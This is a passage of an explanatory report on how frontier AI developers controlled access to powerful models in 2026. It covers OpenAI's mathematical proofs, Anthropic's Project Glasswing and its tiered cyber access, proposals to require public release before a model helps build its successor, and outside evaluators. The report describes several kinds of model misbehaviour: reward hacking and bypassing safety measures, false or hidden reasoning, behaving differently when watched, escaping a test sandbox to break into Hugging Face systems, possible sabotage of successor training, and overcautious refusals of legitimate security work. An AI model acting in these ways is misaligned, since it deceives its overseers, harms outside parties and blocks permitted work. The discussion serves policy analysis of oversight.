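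A successful Lean check confirms that the code proves the statement written in the code, but someone still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code reflects a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

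Claims about how the model works are harder to test than the proofs. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, and that the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. AGMAI had recommended publishing the prompts and the computing time for each problem, but OpenAI did not. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

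The company also withheld the problems the model failed to solve. If each of the 372 families answers one of the 4,000 problems, the success rate was about 9 per cent. If each failure also took three hours, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for every family it published. These figures are rough because OpenAI may have left out successes it considered minor. A list of the failures would help mathematicians judge what the model can do and avoid repeating its unsuccessful attempts.

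An ordinary paying customer can afford three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so on a single problem she is limited more by access to unreleased models than by computing power.

#### What stayed with OpenAI

OpenAI kept the model and most of its reasoning private, releasing only summaries for ten families. It can also decide how much of each later result to publish. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved part of another Millennium Problem, which asks whether the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists, asked by OpenAI to review the work, accepted the result on 10 November and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not publish the 1,147-page written proof, which they do not claim to understand fully. Other researchers can therefore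 use the theorem but will find it much harder to learn from the argument behind it.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes, accuse OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this. ČT24 reports that Buckmaster also wonders whether mathematicians unknowingly gave the company useful information while using its models. If they did, users of OpenAI's public models contributed to a result from its internal model without any say in how the company used their work.

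Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the Millennium Problems, worries that companies could eventually put mathematical knowledge behind paywalls. The mathematics that OpenAI now publishes as a public good would then become a club good. Bridson contrasts the companies' control with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where a research board advised by scientific committees decides who can use the Large Hadron Collider, according to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026).

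In October, the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a $15 million programme to help mathematicians study and use AI results. OpenAI and Anthropic committed $5 million each, and the foundation decides who receives the money, as NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports. The foundation therefore has some control over who gets help, including access to the companies' models, but not over which models the companies provide or how they train them. Access also depends on where a researcher works. The mathematician Ana Caraiani says that no institution in Romania, where she was born, can apply to use the models, although mathematicians there can still read the published proofs.

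## Access for selected partners only

When a developer gives access only to selected partners, most organisations cannot apply to use the model. A Romanian university, for example, cannot apply to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's mathematical models. A developer can restrict a whole model or only some of its functions. The main examples so far come from computer security, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

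### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, and said it did not plan to release it generally. It gave outside organisations access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access.

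The partners were to use the model defensively, to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

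Anthropic itself also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as Mythos had rated them.

Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 per cent. Some had received their reports only recently, and Anthropic may have missed patches that nobody announced. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

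On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

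### The public version and the vetted version

On 9 June, two months after Glasswing began, Anthropic released a public version of the model, Fable 5. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, the restricted version that went to the Glasswing partners, but has stricter safeguards. When a user asks about certain topics, such as cyberattacks, a weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

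Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. The company understood that the order was prompted by a narrow method of getting around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that reason. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with official approval.

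In October Anthropic replaced case-by-case selection with a three-tier application process. The table summarises the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A "red team" looks for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | No default limit |
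| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

All three access tiers include Mythos. Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest restrictions. Most other security teams need only Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer applications for it within two days.

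The latest version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Business customers outside the programme can also use it through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens, about a third of the price in April. So by December 2026 the model was widely available for ordinary work, but its most dangerous functions still required approval.

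### Restrictions on Astra and Argon

OpenAI also restricts access to particular functions. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Only a small group of testers had full access to the model's cyber functions. The group included the US government and some companies, but OpenAI would not tell Fortune (2026) which companies. Approved defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme were to get these functions next, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

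On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it says outperforms Astra on most security tasks. OpenAI first offered it to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, a tier for offensive testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. At the start of December, customers could buy the ordinary version of Astra but still needed OpenAI's approval for advanced cyber work.

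From 30 September, Google restricted the whole of Gemini 4 Argon to governments and companies in the Fairwind Program, which vets organisations and admits only approved teams. Participants may not resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. About two weeks later, Google opened the model to developers and paying subscribers, but not to free users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

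That gave Google time for further testing but gave defenders only a short head start. Serious flaws found with Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch after someone had verified and reported them.

### The case for having few users

Each additional organisation with access to a dangerous tool might misuse it or let someone steal access to it. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure that year is then about 5 per cent with 50 organisations, 18 per cent with 200, and over 99 per cent with 5,000. If the tool could disable a hospital network or a power grid, the harm from one failure might outweigh the benefit of giving thousands more organisations access.

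Careful vetting can partly offset the risk of giving more organisations access. If it reduced each organisation's risk to 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure among 5,000 organisations would be about 39 per cent. The limits on users in Anthropic's upper tiers have a similar purpose, since an organisation with 25 approved users has fewer passwords to lose than one with 10,000.

Narrow access also lets defenders start fixing flaws before attackers get the same tool. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to verify it, write a patch and persuade people to install it. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) similarly argues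 for giving trusted users the best tools first.

Tests give good evidence that these models could help attackers. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in well-protected software. Neither test shows how often real criminals would succeed against defenders watching for them.

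The head start mainly helps those who receive it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the roughly 200 partners Anthropic had by June were 0.1 per cent of the total. Other organisations benefit when a partner repairs software they also use, but no partner will repair a program that only one hospital runs.

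Restrictions can also obstruct the people they are meant to help. Many defenders found that models often refused legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports researchers' complaints that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. As those models improve, restricting a closed model prevents fewer attacks, while approved defenders still face delays and refusals.

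The misuse argument for restricting access is therefore strongest for a few dangerous functions and for a limited time. Once the developer can block those functions reliably, there is less reason to withhold the whole model. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, with safeguards just as robust. If so, better filters can block fewer requests from ordinary users without giving attackers more help.

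### Partners' reasons to stay on good terms

Partner-only access also gives the developer some power over its partners. If it chooses 50 from 5,000 suitable candidates, a partner that lost its place and had to compete again on equal terms would have a 1 per cent chance of regaining it. That chance corresponds to W/S in selectorate theory's loyalty norm, where W is the size of the winning coalition and S is the size of the selectorate.

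The comparison with selectorate theory is loose, since being a partner gives an organization no say in who leads the developer. It is also loose because supporters in the theory feel safe with the current leader and fear that a new one would exclude them, whereas a partner fears that the current developer will end its access. As with the purges that Zeilberger discusses, this insecurity weakens loyalty, which would then depend on whether the partner could get similar access elsewhere.

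A security company might value its access at $10 million a year and think that publicly criticising the developer would raise its risk of losing it by 20 percentage points. Criticism would then cost the company about $2 million a year on average if it had a 1 per cent chance of finding equivalent access elsewhere, but only $200,000 if that chance were 90 per cent.

For the largest partners, the second case is probably more realistic. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have all used Mythos through Glasswing, and Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists all three among OpenAI's partners. The same qualities attracted both developers, so these companies have a much better chance of finding another place than they would if partners were chosen at random. A small testing firm with few credentials would find it harder to replace lost access.

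Anthropic's terms allow it to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The terms do not list public criticism as a violation, and the published accounts of Glasswing do not mention a partner losing access for it. Still, Anthropic decides what counts as a violation, and a company that depends on the tool may prefer not to risk criticizing Anthropic publicly.

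Anthropic also learns a good deal about its partners. By default it keeps data from their use of Mythos for 30 days to watch for misuse, and this data may describe unfixed flaws in their systems. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic is developing a system that would let others store the data themselves.

Partners that sell security services have another reason to keep the group small, because exclusive access gives them an advantage over competitors. The theory likewise predicts that members of a very small coalition will resist newcomers. Even if some Glasswing partners objected to the expansion, Anthropic quadrupled the number of partners in two months and later opened applications to individuals, which made a place in the programme less valuable as a private reward.

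### Supporters or clients

In the theory, supporters have power because the leader needs them. Whether partners have similar power depends on what the developer would lose without them, which varies greatly among Glasswing's members.

Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's main suppliers and shareholders and, like Microsoft, sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Anthropic would find them very hard to replace, while each could probably manage without Mythos. They had this leverage over Anthropic before Glasswing, and joining the programme added little to it.

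A water company or an open-source maintainer is much closer to a client. The $100 million of usage that Anthropic offered partners free would have equalled only 0.3 per cent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, even if they had paid for all of it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). This suggests most of them needed the company more than it needed them.

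Security customers matter more as a group. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive tools as a critical source of revenue, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Competition between developers gives these customers some bargaining power, just as supporters in the theory benefit when a rival bids for them. Well-known partners can also vouch for a developer to governments and other buyers. These advantages give them leverage over prices and services, and perhaps over access rules, but little influence over who runs the company.

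The balance could shift further towards developers if their models became indispensable. Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs warn in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that whoever controls AI that governments and industries depend on could dictate terms to them and resist regulation. Glasswing created only limited dependence, because flaws stay repaired after a partner loses access. A partner that needs the model to check every new version of its software would be much more dependent.

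### Who chooses the defenders

Critics object that one private company decided who could defend themselves with the best available tool. A security firm Anthropic rejected could lose business to a competitor it accepted, and a hospital could remain exposed because Anthropic considered other systems more important. Anthropic's criterion was reasonable, since it favoured partners whose repairs would protect many other people. But those people had no say in the criterion and could not remove Anthropic if it chose badly.

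Anthropic's defenders can reply that no public body was ready to make the choice, and that waiting for one would have delayed repairs while other developers caught up. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually take over this kind of work. The US government did not sign what CyberScoop calls a "scaled-back" executive order on AI security until June, hours after Anthropic announced its expansion.

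Government bodies were better prepared to test models than to decide who could use them. The UK institute and the US government had both helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. When the US government intervened over access, it gave no specific details of the security concern in its letter, according to Anthropic. The company says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

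The reply explains Anthropic's role in April better than its continuing role. Six months later, the company still wrote the criteria and judged applications for the two lower tiers. A rejected applicant can apply to Anthropic again after seven days, but the published terms include no appeal to anyone else.

The US government now takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access, so Anthropic no longer controls that tier alone. This gives a public authority some say over who gets the strongest tools, but that authority represents only one country. A European power company that wants this access needs approval from an American company and a review involving the American government, neither of which answers to European voters.

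## Requiring public release before a model may build its successor

A developer that restricts outside access to a model can let its own researchers use it freely. In November 2026 a dispute began over whether the law should prevent this. Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic were considering keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Two outside writers proposed instead that no model should help build its successor until the public can use it.

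### The debate inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that people at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models. People familiar with the discussions told Mills that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and that researchers had found them difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

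Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. A more capable model finds more ways to cheat, and it may bypass a safety measure if that earns a higher score. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but Mills's sources say the most advanced models write down less of it and sometimes give a false explanation. A company that cannot follow a model's reasoning may not notice when the model helps a user do something dangerous.

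Internal use also carries risks. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility covers how its own staff use models. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models, at least one of them unreleased, got around the restrictions on an internal test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Supporters of internal use think outsiders could still get some access through products for business, science and mathematics. A product might give people only results, as mathematicians got with OpenAI's proofs, or let them set the model a few kinds of task. Others at the companies want to stop training new models, which would avoid the dangers of both release and internal use.

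### Amodei's waiting period

Six days after the Axios report, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a legal limit on internal use. Amodei rejects a complete pause in AI development because he thinks it is infeasible and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but he wants to prevent recursive self-improvement that involves no humans.

Companies have used models for years to do routine research jobs, such as writing code to filter training data, so a law against all such help would forbid too much. Amodei instead proposes a waiting period, in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With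 A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the measure to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, since it would give people time to study a model before it helps build another.

Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, so staff can use the new model to study its faults from the first day.

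The company has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Under the 14-day rule, its researchers could therefore build the next model using one that the public was still waiting for.

Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated how much difference these measures would make. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These are middle estimates from a model with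 wide uncertainty, and the figures for the longer wait are generous because Lifland assumed that it applies to every small improvement.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. If six more generations of Claude would produce an AI that nobody could stop, the rule would delay that AI by only 6 × 14 = 84 days, even if all progress ceased during each wait. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

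A company that waited a long time on its own would lose ground to its competitors. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. But if the danger is as great as Häggström believes, a company should accept that disadvantage.

### Two rules that require release first

Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have the model during it. Under his proposal, a developer could not use a model to build its successor until that model had been public for at least 90 days. He would not require a company to release every model, or to release one before its safeguards were ready. In his example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for AI research unless its public version, Fable, was also available.

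On the day of the Axios report, Brinton had proposed a simpler rule in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*. It would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research, with no fixed wait after release.

The rules' waiting periods start at different times. The table shows the earliest day a company could use a model to build its successor if it finished training the model on day 0.

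| Rule | Model released on day 60 | Model never released |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current practice | After day 14 | After day 14 |
| Amodei's proposed law | After day 60 to 90 | After day 60 to 90 |
| Brinton's rule | Day 60 | Never |
| Patel's rule | Day 150 | Never |

Most of Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos from late February 2026, and Fable came out on 9 June. Under Patel's rule, research use could not have begun until 7 September, more than six months after staff first had the model, though Anthropic would presumably have tried to release Fable sooner. A law would also have to specify what happens when a public model becomes unavailable, as Fable did three days after its launch.

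Brinton argues that hidden progress makes rivals race harder. He also thinks companies could accept the rule because they would still have products to sell. He concedes that the rule would not slow development enough by itself, and a company that released each model as soon as training finished would not have to wait.

Either rule would restrict a large share of Claude use. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. The letter estimates that Anthropic's own use is about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's researchers could keep working during the wait, but they would have to build the next model with an older one.

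### Is a model too dangerous for the public too dangerous for research?

Patel mainly argues that it is inconsistent for a company to trust a model with its own research but not with the public. If a company doubts that the model will refuse dangerous requests, or that its monitors will catch the failures, it should worry even more about letting the model shape its successor. In his view, the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before research use.

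Taken literally, the subset claim is false, because a model could be unfit for public release and still reasonably safe for internal research. One example is a model with no aims of its own that does whatever a user asks. If a company released it to hundreds of millions of people, someone would ask for help with a biological weapon. Inside the company, its users would be a few thousand vetted employees whose requests the company could record and whom it could dismiss, so the model would need far less resistance to hostile users.

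Vetting staff does not fully protect a research model from harmful instructions, because the model also takes in text from web pages, downloaded code and other copies of itself. Any of these could contain a harmful instruction, and a corrupted copy could pass such instructions to the others, as a hostile user would.

Unauthorised people can also gain access. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Vetting employees does not protect against the company's own leaders, who could use an obedient model to make its successors secretly loyal to them, as in Forethought's scenario.

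Patel also argues that monitors which miss a user building a bioweapon would miss a group of AI agents tampering with the next model's training data. But a company could be good at catching one and bad at catching the other, because someone checking for bioweapons can look for a recognisable subject, while sabotage may look like ordinary programming.

Both kinds of monitoring become harder if the model hides its reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests, the share of bad outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with an earlier model to 3.4 per cent with Astra. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and the model began to recognise when researchers were watching and change its explanations. OpenAI says Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Difficulty in monitoring a model is a reason to keep it out of research as well as away from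 the public, whereas vulnerability to hostile users is a much better reason to withhold it from the public alone.

AdamYedidia restates the argument without the subset claim, saying that building a successor has higher stakes than public release, so a company should take the smaller risk first. This version is more convincing, but higher stakes do not always mean higher risk. If a research disaster would be 100 times as bad as the worst misuse, research is riskier only if the disaster is more than a hundredth as likely as the misuse, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either probability.

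The order of the risks also matters only if public use teaches the company something. Amodei's waiting period would already allow 90 days of private testing. Let D be the expected harm from using the model in research after private testing alone, and q the share of that harm that public use would prevent by revealing further faults. Let r be the expected harm from public misuse. Leaving aside the ordinary benefits of release, adding a public period reduces the total harm if

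qD > r

If D is 100, public use must prevent more than 5 per cent of the harm from research when r is 5, and more than 40 per cent when r is 40. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that Patel's amendment depends on users finding faults that testers would miss, as well as on a high D.

AdamYedidia doubts that a public release without problems would be good evidence that a model is safe to use for research. Millions of users would probably discover that a model lies about finished work or deletes files, because they give it varied tasks. They would be much less likely to notice that it sabotages the training of other models, since very few of them train frontier models. A model that recognises when people are watching might also behave better in public than inside a research system with little supervision. Public use would therefore be a poor test for the faults that worry Patel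 most.

### Public models that refuse AI research

Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research. Otherwise, a foreign rival could immediately use a new model to build a successor, while the American company that made the model would have to wait 90 days.

This exception would preserve much of the gap between insiders and outsiders. Suppose a model doubles the speed of AI research, but outsiders can't use it for that research. They could still use it to write better software or plan treatments. The developer would have to wait before building a successor, so its lead might grow more slowly, but outsiders could not use the model to catch up.

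The exception would also make the public test less useful, because independent researchers could not use the public version to find out how much the model speeds up AI development or whether it sabotages that work. A developer could give the full version to some researchers, but it would be choosing its own examiners unless someone else selected them.

It would be hard to decide what the model should refuse, because much frontier research consists of ordinary programming and data analysis. A rival could get past a narrow filter by dividing its project into harmless-looking pieces, while a broad filter would obstruct students and small companies. The filter would also have to withstand users determined to get around it, and doubt that it could was one of the reasons for withholding the model.

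The researchers' protest against Anthropic's policy suggests that users are more likely to accept an open refusal than secretly degraded answers. Patel's rule could require a model to refuse openly, so that outsiders would at least know what was being withheld from them.

### Misuse, rivals and jobs

The misuse argument for partner-only access applies even more strongly to a public release. Patel replies that a company can delay the release until its safeguards are ready. But his rule also gives the company a new reason to decide that they are ready. A developer that fears losing to a rival might release a model of doubtful safety because it could not otherwise use the model for research. The rule would be safer if combined with Amodei's proposal to let the government block releases and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk.

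A company can only build safeguards against abilities it knows about. Early in December, US agencies and eight technology companies called for a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers, after recent advances in cryptography. Zvi Mowshowitz reported this and warned that AI will gain abilities nobody considered in advance, and that some could have terrifying consequences if closed American models lacked a large lead. Ninety days of public use might reveal such an ability, but attackers might find it first.

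Rivals could train their own models on a public model's answers, a technique known as distillation. They could not download the model itself, because its trained parameters would stay with the developer. Seeing what was possible might also push them to work harder to match it. Brinton instead expects public release to make the race less intense, because companies would no longer have to guess what their rivals had in secret. His view is plausible when the leaders are close together, but a public model far ahead of the others could alarm rivals more than a rumour would.

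The waiting period would also reduce the American lead if foreign developers did not observe it. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A three-month delay would use up a quarter to half of that lead. Mozilla estimated a shorter lag for open-weight models, and the same delay would use up a larger share of it.

According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, and so would probably require an international agreement whatever rule the United States adopted.

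Regular releases could also put people out of work sooner. Under the rule, companies couldn't avoid a political reaction to job losses by keeping their research models private, and Patel counts alerting the public and governments among its benefits. Workers get no warning of a model that developers use only in secret, and the first one they encounter might be much more capable. But a warning helps workers only if governments respond with something like retraining or income support. Otherwise, some people will just lose their jobs earlier.

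### Who would check

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that it observes its 14-day wait, as Tech Trenches points out. The company decides when a model has advanced the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Even an honest company can find it difficult to tell safety work from other research. Training on human ratings, for example, began partly as safety research and then helped make chatbots commercially useful. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but he does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff used the model.

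The six-week delay is a little easier to believe. Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

A release-first rule is easier to enforce in one respect, because anyone can see when a model becomes public. An inspector would still have to check which models the company's researchers used and whether the public and internal versions were equally capable, apart from legally permitted safeguards and refusals. For example, a company could give both versions the same name but have the public one use much less computation before answering.

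A rule that covers only "significantly greater capabilities" could also miss a series of small improvements. If the threshold were 5 points on an index, a company could produce three models, each 4 points better than the last, without triggering the rule, although the third would be 12 points above the starting level. Comparing each new model with the latest one that had completed the wait would solve this, because the second model would be 8 points ahead and would trigger the rule.

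Some critics distrust the regulator more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against the officials who would enforce it, and that rules of this kind let established companies shut out newcomers. Patel's rule would leave officials less to decide, because the wait would start on a public date. But it would be harder on a laboratory with investors and no product, which would have to build a product before its new model could help with research.

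### What release would give the public

Under Patel's rule, outsiders would have at least 90 days with a model before it helped build the next one. They could test it themselves instead of relying on a company's account or a redacted report. Security teams could prepare for some of its abilities, and a regulator that already had the power to intervene could act on what users found. Ninety days would rarely be long enough for a legislature to pass a new law.

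People would also be able to use the model, subject to its price and limits. A company could satisfy a badly written rule by charging $10,000 a month and serving a few hundred customers, so the law would need to define public access by price and capacity as well as release date. It would also need to cover more than AI research if its purpose was to spread the benefits widely. Patel's version of the rule would let a company keep a model to itself indefinitely for designing drugs or trading securities, as long as the model did not help build a successor.

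The rule also would not make the company depend on its customers. The company would have to offer them the model, but it could continue its research without subscribers if investors paid for it. Even if most users objected to what they had seen, the company could start using the model for research on the 91st day, unless a government had the power to stop it.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Unlike a release rule, the bill would prevent a company from building such a system no matter how long the public had used its previous model.

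## Widening control without wider release

A law against building superintelligent AI would give the public some control over a technology that nobody could use. Less drastic measures could give outsiders some control over models that companies already use internally. Companies can admit outside evaluators or train a model to refuse some of their own orders, and governments can demand reports or block certain uses. These measures differ most in whether outsiders can stop what a company is doing or only learn about it. Information helps only if someone else has the power and the will to act on it.

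### Anthropic's evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this lets them observe a model as it develops in training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to staff.

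On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun to receive employee-level access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

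Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out a narrow investigation and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

As late as 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

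Formal rights over a review are an imperfect guide to how much the public learns. The older terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic did redact key evidence from METR's study of its research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

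The difference probably arose because the reviewers had read only the risk report, whereas the later team had seen much more confidential data. An evaluator with deeper access sees more information that the company wants to keep secret, so its readers have to take more on trust.

That trust depends partly on who pays. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, so evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, which would remain a problem even if someone else paid them.

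### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table summarises them, based on Zvi's accounts and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must agree to the models, periods and questions |
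| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run; a broader second assessment is still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

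Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence from them and withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

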